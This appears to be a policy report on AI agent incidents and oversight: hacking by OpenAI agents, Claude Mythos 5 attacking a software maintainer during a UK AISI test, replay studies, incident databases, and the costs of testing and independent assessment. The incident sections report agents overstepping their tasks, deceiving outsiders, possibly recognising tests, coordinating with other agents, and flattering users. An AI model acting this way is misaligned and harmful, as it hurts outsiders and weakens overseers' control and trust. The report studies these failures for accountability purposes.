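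Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that OpenAI says it has since improved the monitoring. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, argues that the monitoring OpenAI already used on customers' traffic would have caught the agents. It also argues that OpenAI tends to confuse treating the symptoms of misbehaviour with removing the cause. Better monitoring detects problems sooner, but an agent with the same tendency to misbehave may still act before anyone can stop it.

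It is too early to say whether OpenAI's changes work. Most of the 19 cases happened before the changes, so the list can't show whether new incidents have become less frequent. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Outside tests like this are better evidence of whether a fix works than the company's promise to make one.

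### The UK institute's July incident

AISI responded much faster when its own test went wrong. It had given seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused.

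The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It published its report on 4 August. But nobody had built a monitor to watch this test as it ran, so the agent had up to three days to act.

AISI attributed the incident partly to its own choices. It had given the agents internet access without reconsidering the risk as models improved, hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and had sometimes set up the task so that the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's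 cyber tests. A network restriction can prevent a repeat in this setting even if nobody finds out why the model behaved as it did.

### What the replays could show

The August report left open whether Mythos 5 had believed its targets were fictional. If it had, clearer information might be enough to prevent a repeat. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident.

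A long-running agent periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 corrections, which variously indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet, so that nothing reached anyone outside. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

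After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 corrections. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A simple lack of information therefore can't explain the behaviour, and a reviewer who stopped at that explanation would have recommended an ineffective fix.

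The replays were much less informative about the true cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning let the model finish its task, but they didn't have the training records to test this. They relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. They also didn't reproduce the incident exactly, because they first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the original summary.

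The researchers also couldn't determine whether newer Claude models attack less often only because they recognise tests. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 suspected that its behaviour was being tested in only 2% of the runs the researchers checked for such suspicion, and the newer models suspected this much more often.

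### Lawsuits and a company that ran out of money

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence it might not otherwise publish. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

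State suits reduce one of the problems Shavell describes, because victims don't each have to find a lawyer. But the suits still come late, and a court may need years to decide whether the product caused the harm. The suits may lead OpenAI to change ChatGPT before a court decides, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the suits, bad publicity or new laws caused the change.

Liability is weakest against a company that can't pay. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots and was once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. When it announced the sale, the company said that the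 service will keep running, but that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer.

The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but a company in this position has the weak incentive to take care that Shavell described. As an invented example, suppose a firm with $30 million in assets runs a chatbot that might cause $200 million of harm, and a $4 million safeguard would reduce the chance of that harm from 5% to 1%.

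| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $4 million |
| Expected harm to victims | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total cost to society | $10 million | $6 million |
| Firm's expected payment to victims | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Total cost to the firm | $1.5 million | $4.3 million |

The safeguard saves society $4 million on average, but it costs the firm $2.8 million more than doing nothing, because the firm can pay out at most $30 million. The firm would gain from buying it only if its assets exceeded $100 million. If victims recovered damages in only half of all cases, that threshold would rise to $200 million.

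The incentive also shrinks as a company's finances get worse, which is often when it looks for costs to cut. A large company such as OpenAI has far more to lose, so the attorneys general's suits should influence it more than they would a small competitor.

### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those of other airlines. Partly because of this, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

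After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator. It can demand evidence but can't write rules, so it sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, whose parent department must answer within 90 days but may refuse them. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report later. OpenAI could have given Australia a preliminary report in August instead of making it wait for a complete account.

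| Feature | Aviation | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigator | A permanent public body | Often a research group that the developer invites |
| Access to evidence | Legal power to demand it | Mostly what the developer agrees to share, though EU authorities can demand more |
| Reports of near misses | Confidential and shared across the industry | Mainly each company's own process |
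| Total amount of use | Regulators collect flights and flight hours | Mostly in developers' private logs |
| Response to findings | An official answer is compulsory | The company usually decides whether to respond |
| Repeating the event | Approximate, in a simulator | The same model can run hundreds of times |

AI review has an advantage in the last row. Investigators can rerun an AI system 25 times and change one fact each time, which they can't do with a cockpit crew. An agent's messages and actions also leave a detailed written record, if the developer keeps it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining how an agent used its tools and what it wrote while planning, since either may reveal the cause.

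Independent review is harder to arrange. After four incidents in tests of its own models, Anthropic searched for similar cases, found none as severe, and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate. The access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it is more useful than a selection made by the company. But METR needs Anthropic's consent, and a company with more to hide could refuse. AISI has also shared its transcripts with METR for outside review.

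Even in aviation, review doesn't always lead to action in time. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and the Federal Aviation Administration soon estimated that the type could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. Regulators had detected and reported the problem and largely understood it, but they didn't restrict the aircraft enough while the repair was unfinished.

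### What incident databases can show

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. It scores each case for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed. Twenty-five of the cases involved both overreach and deception, which gives developers reason to test for the two together.

The list can't show how often agents misbehave. If 44 incidents came from 10 million sessions, the rate would be about one in 227,000. If they came from 10 billion, it would be about one in 227 million. A growing list also doesn't mean that agents are getting worse. If recorded incidents doubled from 20 to 40 while sessions quadrupled, the recorded rate would have halved. AISI's count of 10 in 122 runs gives a rate, but only for an unusual hacking test in which some agents reused accounts that others had left behind.

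METR found no case in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. That is mildly reassuring, but the most worrying incidents are also the least likely to appear on the list, because an agent that hid all the evidence might never have been detected.

Late discoveries also distort the dates in incident records. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, the American date, but the government didn't know about it until September, so anyone who counted June's incidents in July would have missed it. Automatic classification adds other errors. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes breaches at named companies, yet its explanation for the classification states that no direct harm had occurred.

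Incident databases are still a good way to show that a type of failure exists and has happened more than once. A tester needs only one well-documented case to write a new test. Finding out whether the repaired system fails less often would require developers to publish the total number of sessions alongside the incidents and describe how thoroughly they searched for incidents.

### Failures that nobody had tested for

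The best argument for review is that it found failures the original tests weren't designed to measure. OpenAI's Medicare agent had an ordinary research task. A test of research skill would normally check whether its figures were right, and a hacking test would have given it a hacking task. Neither would necessarily reveal that an agent might break into a government server to answer a question about spending.

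AISI had designed its challenge to measure how well models could hack, not whether they would deceive bystanders. It also discovered that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used what it left. AISI used what it had learned to build the set of 100 scenarios, and in September it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. In 89% it also stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so nobody can be sure how it would behave on the real internet. Even so, AISI had turned an accident in July into a reusable test within about two months.

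Reviewers can also look for problems that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, then assess whether the model's behaviour might have been the reason. Such conversations are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. But this method would probably have missed much of the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025, because users often enjoyed it.

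## What binding conditions cost and who could enforce them

Testing a system before release has drawbacks even if the system would never have failed. The developer pays for the test, users wait for the product, and some products never appear because they wouldn't earn enough to cover the expense. Nobody has measured these effects for AI agents, because there has never been a market-wide reliability requirement for them. The best evidence on the trade-off comes from medical devices.

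### Coronary stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared the stents on sale in the European Union and the United States from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, private notified bodies checked that a new stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial.

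European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, while American doctors had 11. Four-fifths of the European products never reached the United States, and the rest arrived an average of ten months later. But European doctors knew less about what they were implanting. Only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of those the FDA approved, and the European trials averaged 280 patients, compared with 1,313 for the FDA-approved stents.

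Grennan and Town tested whether the extra evidence was useful by looking at stents that were on sale in Europe while still in American trials. European hospitals' use of these stents grew and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials. Stents without American trials showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, and nobody systematically linked stents to patients' later health.

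Grennan and Town modeled the stent market to estimate the best length for a trial. A longer trial makes a bad choice of stent less likely, but it delays every new product and costs the manufacturer about $1.6 million a month. Total surplus, the value to patients plus manufacturers' profits, was highest when trials lasted 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and was then about 4% to 6% higher than under the European rules. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. The estimated gain for Europe was only about 1% to 3% when the model included what European doctors already learned from American trials.

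The number of missing products overstates the loss from testing. With a year of extra trials, the model predicted 76 new stents over the decade if the expense deterred no manufacturers, but only 32 if they dropped unprofitable products. The best trial length was nearly the same in both cases because the first products to disappear were worse than average. Losing niche products is more serious, because patients gained during that decade from a wider choice of stents rather than better average quality, and products for small groups of patients struggle most to cover a fixed cost.

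Extra testing doesn't always make people better off. Grennan and Town contrast their result with a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that a 1962 American law requiring proof that drugs work had left people considerably worse off.

### From stents to software that changes every month

Grennan and Town advise caution in applying their estimates to other products, but they report how their results change with the circumstances. The figures below assume that manufacturers drop unprofitable products.

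| Assumption | Best extra trial length | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Stents as estimated | 16 months | 3.9% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 7 months | 2.4% |
| Trials cost five times as much | None | None |
| Quality of new products half as uncertain | None | None |
| Quality of new products twice as uncertain | 18 months | 10.2% |
| Trials one-fifth as informative | None | None |
| Trials five times as informative | 9 months | 12.6% |

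A month of testing usually reveals far more about software than about a stent. A retailer can run its refund agent on 3,000 past requests in a day, whereas researchers testing a stent have to recruit patients and follow their health. The last row is therefore the closest match for the refund agent, and it suggests that short tests can be very valuable.

If ordinary use taught doctors as much as trials did, at no extra cost, the best policy in the model would require no additional trials before sale, and total surplus would be up to 18% higher than with testing before sale alone. AI companies are closer to that condition than stent makers were because their systems can log every session, though someone still has to check the logs for mistakes.

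The main difference is that a stent stays the same for years, while the leading AI developers release a new model about every two months. They would release about eight during a 16-month trial. Even a cheap test becomes expensive if a company has to repeat it for every version. At $5 a request, the retailer's test costs $15,000. If the product stays the same for five years, that is $3,000 a year, but repeating the test every month costs $180,000 a year. Monthly testing would cost a retailer with a million refund requests a year 18 cents per request, and one with 20,000 would pay $9 per request. The smaller retailer would do better to keep each version longer and test several updates together. Delaying an update does less harm than delaying a new product, because customers can keep using the old version and miss only the improvement.

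The stent study also can't show what would happen without any testing, because both regions required evidence of safety. The stent buyers were specialists who followed the research closely. A small business choosing an AI agent usually knows much less than the vendor, so compulsory evidence may be more valuable for AI agents than for stents.

### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

The high-risk rules of the AI Act don't apply until December 2027, so every figure for their total cost is a forecast. The most widely cited figures come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a completely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already has such a system would pay less.

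The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that this estimate applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. The study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that only companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements would pay the full 17%. Correcting for the high-risk share alone cuts the total to about €3 billion.

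Industry estimates for a single company are higher than CEPS's maintenance figure. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an estimate of €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification, from the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. That would be 15% of revenue for a company with sales of €2 million and 0.03% for one with sales of €1 billion. The association (KIBV, 2026) also quotes a small legal technology firm that faced about a thousand pages of regulatory material, more than it could systematically study.

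At the other extreme, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in each model, even under the strictest version then proposed. The group used this result to argue for stricter rules. This estimate and the German one can both be right, because a sum that hardly matters to a frontier developer can be a serious burden for a start-up.

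Some of the expense comes from not knowing what the rules require, which was one reason the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which first proposed the postponement, estimated that its simplifications would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler documentation for smaller companies accounts for at least €225 million a year. A published failure rate and test method could also save money, since a company can budget for 3,000 test requests more easily than for an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

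None of these figures subtracts the value of the harm that the rules prevent, so they can't show whether the rules are worthwhile.

### Developers, private assessors and governments

A requirement also needs someone to check whether a system meets it. Each candidate has a different weakness.

| | Developer | Private assessor | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete for the model, limited for customers' settings | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Potentially broad, if the law grants it |
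| Skill | Usually the greatest | Scarce, and often acquired at the developers | Hard to recruit on public salaries |
| Independence | None | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Strong towards developers, but open to political pressure |
| Speed | Fast | Depends on the number of assessors | Slow if understaffed |

Developers have so far made few commitments that an outsider could enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many companies write only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and several measure risk against what competitors do, so the whole industry could lower its standards together. The criteria build on a framework that one of the researchers helped write, and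 they concern catastrophic risk, not everyday reliability. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most of the 12 could improve considerably by copying each other.

Private assessors could be more independent. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and two colleagues object that current plans for IVOs concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They want IVOs to examine reliability in particular uses as well. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger role for evaluators, but their account of the obstacles is discouraging.

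An assessor needs information from both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. When Michigan's auditor examined an algorithm at the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside vendor for the data and failed to supply complete, timely records. Evaluators of frontier models also report limited access and very short deadlines. Few people have the skills to assess these systems, and many of them share professional circles and opinions with developers' staff, so they may overlook the same risks.

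Money can also compromise a private assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger when AI developers choose and pay their evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This should help evaluators see more, but the developers still control the terms. The same month, California passed a law that lets the state designate IVOs but doesn't require any developer to use one.

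### Whether governments have the capacity

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thinks that government assessors deserve more attention. She points out that private assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but only about five companies develop frontier models. Officials could evaluate those models directly, perhaps sooner than anyone could build an industry of certified private assessors. This argument doesn't extend to ordinary reliability requirements, which could cover thousands of products.

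Khan mainly criticizes a deadline in OpenAI's June blueprint. If the federal evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model without penalty, so the requirement is weakest when the evaluator has the most work. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. Khan thinks that budget would be tightest for expert staff and secure computing facilities.

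An evaluator with too few staff could quickly fall behind. If five developers each release six models a year, the evaluator has 30 to examine. Three teams that each take six weeks per model can finish 26, so four would be released unexamined, and more if several arrived at once. A fourth team would provide enough capacity on average, but not for every surge in releases.

New York is building some capacity of its own to test AI systems. In November 2026 it announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will use computing power from the state's Empire AI programme, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Its researchers will study, among other questions, whether AI systems are secure, open to manipulation or likely to produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes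 New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). A donor has given $30 million, and the state and its university system are adding $25 million, according to Sina Finance's *纽约州州长霍楚尔推出全美首个州级AI测试项目* (2026).

The centre will be independent of developers, but Sina Finance reports that its researchers will get only the information that companies must disclose by law, and that models still in development will stay confidential. The researchers can therefore check a company's public claims, but they can't examine a model before its release unless the company agrees. The state's separate AI oversight office is very new and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

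Other governments have similar gaps. The European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for the extra tasks in its proposal, 15 of whom could be reassigned from existing staff. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

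### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator with full power to stop a product can still fail if it relies too heavily on the company's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated part of the certification of new aircraft to manufacturers under a programme that Congress had mandated, so Boeing employees checked some of Boeing's work on the government's behalf. The 737 MAX went into service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A faulty reading triggered MCAS before both 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

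Staff of the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors they identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions about the design, concealment, conflicts of interest among people representing the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had assumed that pilots unfamiliar with MCAS could cope if it went wrong. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on some design issues.

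The aircraft had met the formal requirements. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, according to Good Morning America. Independent inspectors would not have been enough if they had only checked compliance with requirements that rested on the same faulty assumptions, so reviewers also need the freedom to question the test itself.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say in which of their employees act on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. Congress kept this system of delegation, without which the FAA would need many more engineers. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that FAA offices were understaffed and that delegated staff still risked undue pressure.

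The AI Act lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, which delegates more than the FAA did. Self-assessment may be reasonable for some of these systems, since many can do less damage than an airliner. It is much harder to defend for a system that makes irreversible decisions about people who didn't choose it.

### Rules that would reduce the costs

Lawmakers can avoid some of the expense by requiring outside assessment only where failure would be serious. Kalkar and colleagues would consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how autonomously the system acts, and whether people can contest its decisions. The same model might need an assessor if it screened job applicants but would not need one if it drafted emails. The duties should also increase gradually. Khan warns that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up just as it becomes large enough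 to compete at the frontier.

A common fund could make the cost fairer and stop companies from choosing a lenient assessor. Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, companies pay fees on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator chooses and pays the assessor. If an assessment costs $100,000, a company with $1 million in revenue would normally spend a tenth of its revenue on it. With a fee of 0.1% of revenue, that company would pay $1,000, and a company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $1 million. A company could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest, but it couldn't pick its own. The assessor would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the result, with no bonus for finding more failures, since that would reward exaggeration.

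Deadlines protect developers from an evaluator that never finishes, but a missed deadline need not lead to automatic release. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. If the evaluator missed that too, the law could allow release to a limited number of users, which would put pressure on the evaluator without exposing everyone to an unexamined system. The evaluator would need enough staff to keep such releases exceptional.

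Written reasons and a right of appeal would limit political misuse, but someone has to hear the appeals. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about access to an arbitrator and disputes about findings to a panel of assessors who took no part in the original work. The assessor would only supply evidence, and a regulator or court would decide what follows from it. If a developer withheld information, the assessor could report that the evidence was insufficient rather than pass the system. These procedures have to be quick, because a six-month appeal could outlast three versions of the model.

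The amount of re-testing can depend on the size of the update. The retailer could run all 3,000 requests when it changes the model and 300 new ones after a minor change to the agent's instructions. With two new models and ten minor changes a year, this would cost $45,000, compared with $180,000 for running the full test every time. The shorter test would nearly always catch a rise in the failure rate to one in 50, but an agent that had started to fail on one request in 300 would have a 37% chance of passing. The retailer would have to rely on its clerks' weekly checks to find that smaller decline.
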